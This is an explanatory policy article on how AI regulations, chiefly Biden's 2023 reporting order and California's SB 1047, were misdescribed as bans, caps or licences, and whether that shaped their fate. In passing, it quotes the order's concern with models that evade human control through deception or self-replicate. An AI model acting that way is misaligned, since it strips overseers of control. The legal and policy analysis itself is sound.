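# How misdescribing an AI rule's legal force affects its political survival

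## What an AI rule can require, and how its force gets misdescribed

AI regulation consists of the laws, orders and official agreements that govern how companies build, release and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Governments in the United States, the European Union and India have written rules for companies that develop or offer AI models. Many of these rules only require a company to disclose information, such as by publishing a safety policy, labeling a product or notifying an office. Critics, and sometimes reporters, have nonetheless described such rules as bans, caps on model size, licensing schemes or threats of prison. Some of the rules did not survive and others were weakened, but it is much less clear how far these descriptions were responsible.

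A rule's legal force is what it requires or forbids and the consequences for people who disobey. A misdescription is a claim about what a rule requires that contradicts the rule's text at the time of the claim. To spot one, a reader needs to know the kinds of legal force a rule can have.

### The scale of legal force

Developers make a model by training it, which means running large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training takes weeks or months, and a rule can apply before it starts, while it runs or once the model is finished. The table gives the typical form of each kind of rule, from weakest to strongest.

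| Kind of rule | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Nothing by law; the developer may share its plans | Nothing by law | Nothing by law; the developer may offer officials early access |
| Disclosure duty | Publish a safety policy, if the rule asks for one | Usually nothing | Publish a report when releasing the model |
| Reporting duty | Notify an agency, if the rule covers plans | Keep the agency informed, if the rule covers work in progress | Send the agency test results or reports of incidents |
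| Duty of care | Assess the risks and take reasonable precautions | Keep the precautions up | Go on reducing foreseeable risks; face liability for carelessness |
| Licence | Obtain permission, if the licence covers training | Obey the licence's conditions | Obtain permission to release, if the licence covers release |
| Cap | Plan a run that stays under the set quantity | Stop before exceeding it | Add no further training that would exceed it |
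| Ban | Do not start, if the ban covers training | Stop any run already under way | Do not release or use what the ban covers |

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, belongs on the top row, at least on paper. Its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines.

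Disclosure and reporting differ in who receives the information, and one law can require both, as California's SB 53 of 2025 does. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), its disclosure duties require developers to publish a safety framework and to post a report before making a new frontier model available. Its reporting duties require them to send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to report critical safety incidents. While drafting the bill, legislators dropped public disclosure of risk assessments for models that a company uses only internally and required confidential summaries for the state office instead, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. A company worried about trade secrets might well prefer the reporting duty, so the order of these two rows is approximate.

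A duty of care instead sets a standard of conduct and leaves a court or regulator to decide, often after something has gone wrong, whether the developer met it. It still affects what developers do beforehand. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of models costing at least $100 million in computing power to set up governance programmes before training, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

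A licensing rule requires a developer to get approval before it can proceed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. It compares the deployment licence to drug regulation, where a company can sell a medicine only after proper testing, and suggests that a development licence might require adequate security against theft before a training run begins. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers three points at which an agency could withhold approval: training, release of the model's parameters, and access through the developer's servers.

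Licensing also had prominent backers in Washington. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) cites Senate testimony in its favour from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, and a framework from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley. It was therefore accurate to say in 2023 that American politicians were considering AI licences, but it would be a mistake to describe a rule as licensing if it does not require a licence.

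True caps exist mostly in proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Aaron Scher and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with a "hard prohibition" on training above a set amount of computation, slightly below what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. A rule can also ban AI uses without setting a compute limit. Texas, for instance, prohibits specific categories of use, according to *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's survey of American and European rules.

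The scale ranks obligations, but penalties can change the order. While SB 53 was moving through the legislature, its maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which weakened the bill without changing its requirements. A company may also worry more about a reporting duty with a ruinous fine than about a licence that officials grant to every applicant.

### FLOP and compute thresholds

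Many AI rules apply only to models above a certain size, usually measured by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each operation, such as an addition or multiplication, is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations for a reporting duty, and the EU AI Act sets one of 10^25 for safety duties.

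FLOP, the total number of operations in a training run, is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running it for a week yields about 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

Regulators like to measure training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and it tends to rise with a model's abilities. But the measure is crude. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that a developer can train a capable model cheaply on the outputs of another model, so a threshold will miss some risky models and catch some harmless ones. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They propose using thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer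 look, and generally leaving the choice of safeguards to later testing.

A worked example shows how large 10^26 is. Take a company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations per second:

100,000 × 4×10^14 = 4×10^19 FLOP per second

10^26 ÷ 4×10^19 = 2.5×10^6 seconds, or about 29 days

The word "useful" matters because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta got 400 trillion operations per second from each of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, about 41% of the theoretical maximum. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 18–21% on newer chips with a much higher peak, which gives a similar rate of 410 to 470 trillion operations per second per chip. At the rate Meta reported, its cluster would have needed about 177 days to reach 10^26 operations. Meta budgeted 3.8×10^25 operations for its largest Llama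 3 model, which is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is no longer unusual. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers each had computing capacity equivalent to roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's earlier study, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

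### The same number under three rules

Suppose the company starts its run on March 1. It passes 10^26 FLOP late on March 29.

If that figure triggers a report, the company sends the agency the information the rule specifies, before or after the date depending on the wording, and keeps training. It can run the chips through April and double the total without asking permission. If it forgets to file, it owes whatever penalty the rule sets, but the training itself was lawful.

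If the law requires a licence for training, the company must have permission before the run passes the figure. In practice it needs permission before March 1, since few firms would start a run they might have to abandon. If the agency needs 90 days, the company must apply by December 1. A refusal stops the project, or at least sends it back for changes. If the law required a licence only for release, the company could train in March as planned but could not release the finished model until the agency approved it.

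Under a cap, the company can't apply for permission to continue. It must stop on March 29, however safe the model looks and however much paperwork the company is willing to do. It can still look for better data or more efficient methods, because a cap on computation doesn't limit capability directly.

A number in a statute is very little guide to the statute's force. Some rules use two numbers for different purposes. The US Treasury's rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe it, requires notification of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and prohibits certain deals above 10^25. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found the same structure in several proposals for international agreements. They call a threshold "strict" when it prohibits what lies above it and "regulated" when it triggers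 licensing or monitoring. Two of the proposals they compare would require licences from 10^25 FLOP and forbid training above 10^27.

Everyday vocabulary blurs the distinction, and people who favour regulation use it too. Heim and Koessler introduce compute thresholds as "limits", although they want them to trigger scrutiny. The white paper *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls 10^25 FLOP "an initial ceiling", although developers may cross it and then face closer scrutiny. Someone who reads about a "10^26 limit" in a news report could conclude in good faith that the law caps model size.

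### Five kinds of claim

People often call every hostile statement about a bill "misinformation", even though the claims need quite different evidence. To separate them, suppose a state passes a Model Notice Act, which requires developers to tell a state office about any training run above 10^26 FLOP within 30 days and fines those who don't. The bill originally required a permit, but a committee removed that requirement in May. The governor signs the bill in September, and in October five people criticise it.

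A columnist writes that the Act "makes it illegal to train a model above 10^26 FLOP". This is false, as anyone can confirm by reading the Act.

A trade association tells its members that they "need a permit before training". That was true of an earlier draft, but by October it is a misdescription too. It may come from an old briefing that nobody updated, and the remedy is to show people the amendment. Real texts also change between drafts. According to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands On AI Oversight* (2026), an earlier version of the June 2026 executive order reportedly asked for up to 90 days of government access to new models, and the signed version cut this to 30.

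An investor predicts that "start-ups will stop at 9×10^25 to stay out of it, so this will work as a cap". This is a claim about the law's effect, so it can't be refuted by reading the text. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also raise the possibility that developers might train only up to existing thresholds to avoid regulation. Evidence would come from what companies do, such as a cluster of training runs just below the threshold. The prediction looks weak if the law requires only a short notice, since filing one would cost little for a firm that can buy 100,000 chips. It becomes stronger if the filing exposes the firm to lawsuits.

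A state senator who warns that "in three years this notice will be a permit" is predicting that legislators will tighten the rule. She may be wrong, but she hasn't misstated the Act. She could also point to people who want the rule tightened. Under the proposal for new AI institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a compute threshold could also trigger audits or risk assessments before a training run starts. An analysis in Just Security argues that although the June 2026 order expressly disclaims licensing, it "builds the scaffolding" for a mandatory regime.

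Finally, a podcast host says that the sponsors "wrote it to protect the big labs from competition". This is a claim about the sponsors' private aims. Emails, donations or testimony might support it, but the wording of the Act rarely settles it. Developers must give the same notice whether or not the claim is true.

A slogan like "This is a ban" is harder to classify because it can be a false statement about the rule's text or a prediction about its effect, and the speaker may not have decided which. The context usually helps. A critic who explains how a filing requirement would drive companies out of the market is making a prediction, while one who cites a nonexistent clause forbidding training is misdescribing the law.

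### Testing whether a misdescription mattered

A false claim about a rule can reach millions of people without affecting the rule's survival. The same two questions apply to cases in every country: did an amendment, a veto message or a repeal text take up the misdescription, and what else could explain the outcome?

Suppose the governor had vetoed the Model Notice Act because it "prohibits large models". The stated reason for the veto would then contain the misdescription, which is about as direct as evidence of its effect gets, although politicians sometimes give convenient reasons. If legislators instead added a clause saying that nothing in the Act requires approval before training, they would be responding to the false reading while keeping the rule. If they raised the threshold to 10^27 after small firms complained about legal costs, that would suggest they were responding to an accurate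 objection.

A misdescription that first circulates after the decision can't have caused it. Rival explanations include lobbying over cost, fear of foreign competition, a change of government, and preemption, in which federal law or policy displaces state law on the same subject. A misdescription may also have influenced a vote without leaving a record, because legislators can vote against a bill without giving a reason. In that case, its influence remains unproven.

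The June 2026 order shows why the second half of the test is necessary. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for such language, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The clause therefore responds to the fear of a licence, but that fear was based on real proposals. Axios also reported that some people involved wanted to make the framework mandatory, and according to Just Security, the idea of an approval agency for AI, modelled on the one for medicines, had been circulating in Washington for weeks. A policy dispute is enough to explain the clause, even if nobody misdescribed the order.

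## The 2023 US order to report large training runs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Most of it instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 created a reporting duty for private companies that train very large models or own the computers needed to do it. Two of Silicon Valley's best-known investors described that duty as a limit on mathematics. Donald Trump promised to repeal the order, won the 2024 election and revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day in office.

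### What section 4.2 required

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. The order defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

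Model developers had to tell the government about:

- their training, both under way and planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who stole them could run as a working copy) and how the company secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things, and what the company had done in response

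The National Institute of Standards and Technology was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, so a company that had run none had no results to send. Cluster owners had to report only their clusters' existence, location and computing power.

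The order left the technical conditions for reporting to the Secretary of Commerce and set default figures to apply until the Secretary defined them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with some different figures.

| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
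| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | Over 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Networking of a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second, in a single data centre | Over 300 gigabits per second, with no single-site condition |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

The phrase "without sparsity" made a large difference. Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the headline figure. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*, a law firm's note to clients, used an advertised speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second for Nvidia's H100 and put the order's cluster threshold at about 50,000 chips. Meta's figures for the same chip imply a maximum of about 980 trillion without the shortcut:

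10^20 ÷ (1.979×10^15) ≈ 50,500 chips

10^20 ÷ (9.8×10^14) ≈ 102,000 chips

On that reading, Commerce's proposal would have roughly doubled the size of cluster that a company could own without reporting it.

Few companies came near the model threshold at first. Morrison Foerster calculated that the threshold was about 318 times the computation used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020. It also cited a report that officials had set the threshold to exclude current models and cover the next generation.

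Section 4.2 did not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model, and it did not limit model size. The nearest thing to a prohibition was in the order's cloud computing provisions, which required Commerce to propose regulations for American cloud providers. Under these regulations, providers would report large training runs by foreign customers and stop supplying foreign resellers that refused to provide the same information. A reseller could lose service for withholding a report, regardless of the model's size.

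The duty to report was nonetheless real. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order itself set no penalty, but section 705 of the Act makes it a crime to wilfully refuse information the government has lawfully demanded, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A critic could therefore have said accurately that a developer could face prison for refusing to report a large training run, though not for carrying one out.

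### The Commerce Department's rule

On January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security did not propose a permanent rule until September 11, when it published the proposal in the Federal Register (2024) and invited comments until October 11.

Under the proposal, a company would email the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, acquiring a cluster above the threshold, or planning to do either within six months. An email due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would get 14 days to fix an incomplete filing and seven to clarify an answer. A company with nothing new to report would confirm this every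 quarter, and could stop after seven confirmations in a row. Companies would not have to pause training while waiting for the bureau to reply.

Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Agencies can underestimate such burdens, but even several times as much staff time would cost little compared with a training run.

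The proposal went beyond the order in one place. Commerce said section 4.2 mandated four categories of information, but the order lists only three. The department added the fourth, "other information" about safety, reliability or risks to national security, and its draft also let the bureau ask about subjects beyond those listed. A company could fairly complain that it didn't know what the government would ask. But that is an objection to the breadth of a reporting duty, and lawyers advising the industry recognised the proposal as a reporting duty. Morrison Foerster wrote of "compelled disclosures", and Mayer Brown (2024) told clients that Commerce was proposing a mandatory reporting requirement.

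Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, so the quarterly reports never began. The reporting duty was applied mainly through the January 2024 survey.

### What Andreessen and Horowitz said about it

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. In *Trump Vs. Biden*, a podcast episode of July 16, they compared the two candidates' technology policies and endorsed Trump (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024). Then and later, they made several of the five kinds of claim about the order, and only some of their statements are misdescriptions.

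The plainest misdescription is in the episode's list of topics, where The Ben & Marc Show (2024) labelled one segment a discussion of an "Executive Order limiting math operations in AI". The order required companies to report training runs that used more than a set number of operations, but it did not limit how many they could use.

Horowitz made the same mistake. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024), a copy of an Associated Press story, reports that he asked on a podcast that summer what if 10^26 is "the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" Under Biden's order, a company that needed a model of that size could have trained it and sent Commerce the reports. The question is troubling only if 10^26 is a cap. Horowitz also objected to limits on "how much math you're allowed to do", which again describes a cap. He may have meant that a reporting threshold would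 later become a limit, which is a defensible prediction, but he spoke as if the limit already existed.

Andreessen also complained about a cartel. Fortune quoted him as warning that the administration would "enshrine basically an OPEC of AI", after the oil exporters' group that coordinates production, and asking whether officials were doing so out of ignorance or on purpose. His complaint is partly a prediction that the rules would leave AI to a few big firms. The order's thresholds count against that prediction, because the reporting duty fell on those big firms and not on smaller developers. A start-up would have had to report only once it was running one of the largest training runs in the world. The complaint is also a claim about officials' private aims, and the order's text is limited evidence of those. In section 2 the White House promised to support small developers and to stop dominant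 firms from using chips, computing power and data against competitors. Officials could have written that and still wanted a cartel, but showing that they did would take evidence from outside the order.

The investors' evidence came from a meeting where, Andreessen said on the podcast, he and Horowitz warned officials that regulating AI as a technology could mean banning areas of mathematics. He said he was quoting the reply "verbatim": the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, could do so again, and would classify any area of mathematics that was "leading in a bad direction". In *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026), Horowitz described what appears to be the same exchange. He recalled arguing that regulating models amounts to outlawing mathematics, and the official answering, "Yes, we can do that", with the same comparison to nuclear physics.

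The two versions agree on the comparison but differ in what the official committed to. In Andreessen's version the official announces what the government will do, while in Horowitz's the official agrees that the government has the power, in reply to Horowitz's own description of regulation. Either remark could reasonably alarm an investor, but neither describes the order, since section 4.2 gave nobody the power to classify research. Andreessen's version is best read as a report of what officials might do next, and it could be checked against another participant's notes or testimony.

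Andreessen went further after the election, telling the journalist Bari Weiss in a December 2024 interview that officials had told him and Horowitz "flat out" not to fund AI start-ups, as TechCrunch (2024) reported. Mind Matters reproduced a longer passage in which he dated the meeting to May 2024 and described a plan for Biden's second term. Under that plan, two or three large companies would build AI under direct government control, and there would be no start-ups. Because this is a claim about officials' aims and future policy, the absence of such a plan from an order signed seven months before the meeting doesn't refute it.

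OpenAI's Sam Altman disputed Andreessen's account when Weiss asked him about it on the same podcast. "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing," he said, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He said he had attended meetings between the administration and AI companies, and that nobody had proposed letting only a few companies build AI in return for obedience. He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to arrange such a deal.

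Altman's denial has limits too. He was talking about meetings he attended and did not claim to have been at Andreessen's. OpenAI would also have been an obvious member of any protected group, which gave him a reason to deny that one was planned. He had also told the Senate in 2023 that he favoured licensing AI. His account makes a settled deal with the large companies less likely, but it does not rule out that a White House official said something rash to two investors. TechCrunch pointed out that nobody knew who else was in the room or how they would remember the conversation.

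People kept repeating the story long after the order was revoked. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group's site, reported that David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser, had endorsed Andreessen's account in March 2026. In an interview with the podcaster Patrick O'Shaughnessy (2026), Horowitz added a new claim that Biden's last executive order had made it illegal to sell a GPU, the type of chip used to train AI, "without federal government approval". Executive Order 14110 contains no such requirement. Horowitz may have had in mind the AI Diffusion Rule, a Commerce regulation of January 2025 that expanded licence requirements for exports of advanced chips. That rule was separate from the order and did not require a licence for every chip sale. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the Trump administration told officials not to enforce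 it.

Journalists with no stake in the dispute also misdescribed the order. The Associated Press story gave the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", confusing the total number of operations with a speed. A cluster that fast would need about 100 billion H100s. A caption on KSL's copy of the story said the order "placed operational limits on AI". Fortune, introducing the investors' complaints, said the order would "regulate who could operate supercomputers". Even readers who had never heard of Andreessen could have got the false impression from ordinary news coverage that Biden had capped AI.

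Defenders sometimes understated the order's legal force. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* described Biden's approach as a voluntary, light-touch programme. The testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the government's AI Safety Institute were voluntary, but the reports under section 4.2 were compulsory.

### The critics' strongest case

Critics who read the order correctly still had serious objections, beginning with its legal basis. An executive order can bind private companies only if the president is using a power granted by the Constitution or Congress. Morrison Foerster identified this as the main open question. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, and any major use of that Act must serve the national defence. Congress defined national defence to include military and energy production, homeland security and protecting critical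 infrastructure.

Commerce answered that the Act expressly lets the government demand information for studies of the industrial base. The department argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI, so officials needed to know whether the best models would be available to those companies, work reliably and withstand cyberattacks. It said it asked about dangerous capabilities because the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who might use models with those capabilities.

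This was a respectable argument, and stronger for a request for information than it would have been for an order to stop training. But section 4.2 was also a general AI safety policy fitted into a statute about military supply. The Act was a better basis for asking whether the armed forces could depend on a model than for imposing a permanent quarterly duty on companies that might never sell to them. The order was revoked before any court had ruled on whether the Act authorized section 4.2.

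Another objection was that the threshold could be lowered. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis", and set no minimum. A future Secretary could have lowered the threshold to 10^25 or 10^24 and brought in many more companies without a vote in Congress. Commerce appeared to be moving the other way. It proposed a looser definition of a large cluster and suggested that later updates might limit the number of companies affected. This offered start-ups some reassurance in 2024, but it would not have bound the next Secretary.

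Researchers also objected that compute is a crude proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, found "no clear scientific support" for such thresholds, the Associated Press reported. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face thought that officials had chosen the metric in good faith but that it was already becoming obsolete. Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, agreed that the criticism was legitimate but said it was not a reason to do nothing.

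Morrison Foerster also expected some companies to build models and clusters just below the thresholds, especially if they did not want to share sensitive information with the government. Nvidia had similarly designed chips to fall just under American export limits. The firm's forecast is the best version of the prediction that the order would work as a cap, but the order did not last long enough to test it. Grok-3, the first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's data, came out a month after the revocation.

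The order's text supported the fear that stricter rules would follow. Section 4.4 asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use of these models". Section 4.3 told officials to work towards making safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure. A venture capitalist reading those passages in 2024, when senators were proposing licences, had good grounds to see the reporting duty as a first step towards licensing, because an agency must know who is conducting large training runs before it can license them. Critics later raised much the same fear about Trump's own order of June 2026.

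Andreessen and Horowitz could have made this case without misdescribing the order, though an accurate version would have been harder to fit into a question about curing cancer. They could have said that Biden was using a Korean War-era statute to collect trade secrets, with a reporting threshold that officials could lower, while his staff studied stronger controls.

### Why Trump revoked it

Trump opposed the order well before the investors' podcast. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, about five weeks after Biden signed it, he promised to cancel it and linked the promise to the use of AI for censorship. The Republican Party pledged to repeal it in the platform it released on July 8, 2024, eight days before the episode appeared.

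Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces the podcast passage in which Andreessen read the pledge aloud. In his reading, the pledge called the order dangerous, said it hindered innovation and imposed radical ideas on AI, and promised development rooted in free speech and human flourishing. The complaint about innovation is a prediction about the order's effects. The complaint about radical ideas fits the order's long passages on equity and civil rights much better than its reporting requirement for training runs. The pledge, as he read it, did not call the order a cap, a ban or a licence.

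The investors may have influenced Trump in private. They said on the podcast that they had dined with him at his golf club ten days earlier and talked about AI policy. Techdirt says he rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but the passages it quotes show only that Andreessen and Horowitz discussed the pledge with him and "confirmed" it. Trump had already made the promise in Iowa seven months earlier, so they did not give him the idea, though they could have strengthened his commitment or affected its wording.

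Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, in a single order that also rescinded dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to climate. He gave one justification for all the repeals, accusing the previous administration of spreading unpopular and radical practices through the government. Three days later he signed an order specifically about AI, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which treated the earlier AI policies as obstacles to innovation and called for AI systems free of ideological bias. In a fact sheet on that order, the White House complained of burdensome requirements and unnecessary government control over AI development.

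Of these reasons, "government control" is the closest to the investors' description. The phrase could refer to a reporting duty, though someone who had heard about a 10^26 limit might take it to mean more. But the White House did not justify the repeal by saying that Biden had capped the size of models or made companies ask permission to train them. On the first half of the test, then, the stated reasons for the repeal do not clearly reflect the misdescription.

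The change of government is enough to explain the order's cancellation, without any misdescription of its legal force. A president can cancel a predecessor's executive order without a vote, hearing or public comment. Trump had promised to cancel this one, his party had adopted the promise, and he cancelled many others on the same day. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in 2024, his administration would normally have needed a second rulemaking to repeal it, and might have faced a lawsuit over its reasons. It could still have declined to enforce the rule in the meantime.

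Misdescription could have had an indirect effect, through money and endorsements. The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* reported that Andreessen gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump and regarded the election as existential for AI, cryptocurrency and start-ups. If he believed his own description of the order, it may have contributed to his decision to support Trump. But AI was one of several grievances for Andreessen, the order's most prominent critic. On the July podcast he called Biden's proposal to tax unrealised capital gains the "final straw", and he was also angry about cryptocurrency enforcement.

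A Democratic successor would probably have kept the order, however many podcasts claimed that it banned mathematics. Trump had reasons to revoke it even if everyone had described section 4.2 correctly. The repeal left in place the Defense Production Act and the 2012 order that had delegated the act's information-gathering powers to Commerce, so the legal authority that Biden's officials had relied on remained.

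## California's vetoed safety bill, SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The bill would have made developers of very large AI models take precautions against catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or the sabotage of a power grid. The Legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Before the veto, critics said that the bill would make developers prove their models safe, jail them for honest mistakes, outlaw open-weight models (which anyone can download, run and modify) and burden start-ups. The leading critics included Andreessen Horowitz, also a leading critic of Biden's order, and Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups.

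These claims are harder to judge than those about Biden's order because legislators had amended the bill six times by June 5 and kept amending it into August. A statement that was accurate in May could be false by July. The bill also had much more legal force than a reporting duty, and Wiener sometimes made it sound milder than it was.

### What the bill required

The first version of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer would have had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters much easier to cause, including mass deaths from biological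 or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

A developer that could rule this out would certify its reasons under penalty of perjury and escape most of the other duties. Any other developer would have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing its tests and precautions. It would also have to "refrain" from training or releasing the model while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would collect the paperwork, issue guidance and charge fees.

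Legislators rewrote much of this in June. The June 5 text of the renamed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. A larger rewrite followed two weeks later, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains it clause by clause. This rewrite removed the exemption for developers that could rule out a hazardous capability and added rules for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The table compares these versions with the one the Legislature sent to the governor.

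| | February | Late June | August, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3×10^25 operations | The same, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, to earn the exemption | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk |
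| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | From 2028, a certificate from an accredited auditor before release | From 2026, an audit every year |
| Shutdown | All copies held by "a person" | "A covered model", and derivatives that the developer controls | Models and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Lying to the state | Perjury, in exemption certificates | Perjury, in all compliance certificates | Civil liability |
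| Oversight | Frontier Model Division | The Division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, with an existing agency writing regulations |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the model's development cost, then 30% | The same | Up to 10% of its computing cost, then 30%, and only after harm or an imminent threat |

Under the August text, a developer that had spent $150 million on computing power could have owed up to $15 million for a first violation and $45 million for a later one.

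Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary by a supporter of the bill, sums up the bill's safeguards as mostly having a policy, telling people what it is and following it. That describes much of the text, which required developers to publish a redacted protocol and report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. But the bill also imposed a duty of care, and section 22603(c) prohibited developers from releasing a model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. This conditional ban depended on a model's danger, and no model was unlawful because of its size.

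The June version of the bill came close to requiring a licence. From 2028, a developer could not have released a covered model without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor. The committee denied that the bill created a "state-sponsored licensing regime", and it was right in the sense that a private auditor would have issued the certificate. But it was reasonable to call this a licence in practice until legislators replaced the certificate with an annual audit.

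Wiener was at first less careful than the committee. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), dated May 20, he wrote that the bill "doesn't ban training or deployment of any models", but the bill's text that day still directed developers to refrain from both when the risk was unreasonable. The committee later observed that "refrain" might require only a sincere effort, which partly supports Wiener's claim. However, its own amendments then made the ban on dangerous releases explicit and dropped the one on training. By July 1 he was making the narrower, accurate claim that the bill did not ban models above a certain size.

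### Proving that a model is safe

Critics often said that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of a model could end in catastrophe. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which checks four common claims against the bill's text, gives the example of a letter in which Caltech researchers called that degree of confidence "virtually impossible". The researchers were right about AI, because testers cannot find everything a large language model can do.

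This description of the bill was closest to the truth in the spring. A developer that wanted the exemption had to rule out hazardous capabilities before the model existed, though only "reasonably". But developers could train a model without the exemption. The California Legislature made this clearer in April, when it changed a summary of the bill to "authorize" rather than "require" a developer to make the determination.

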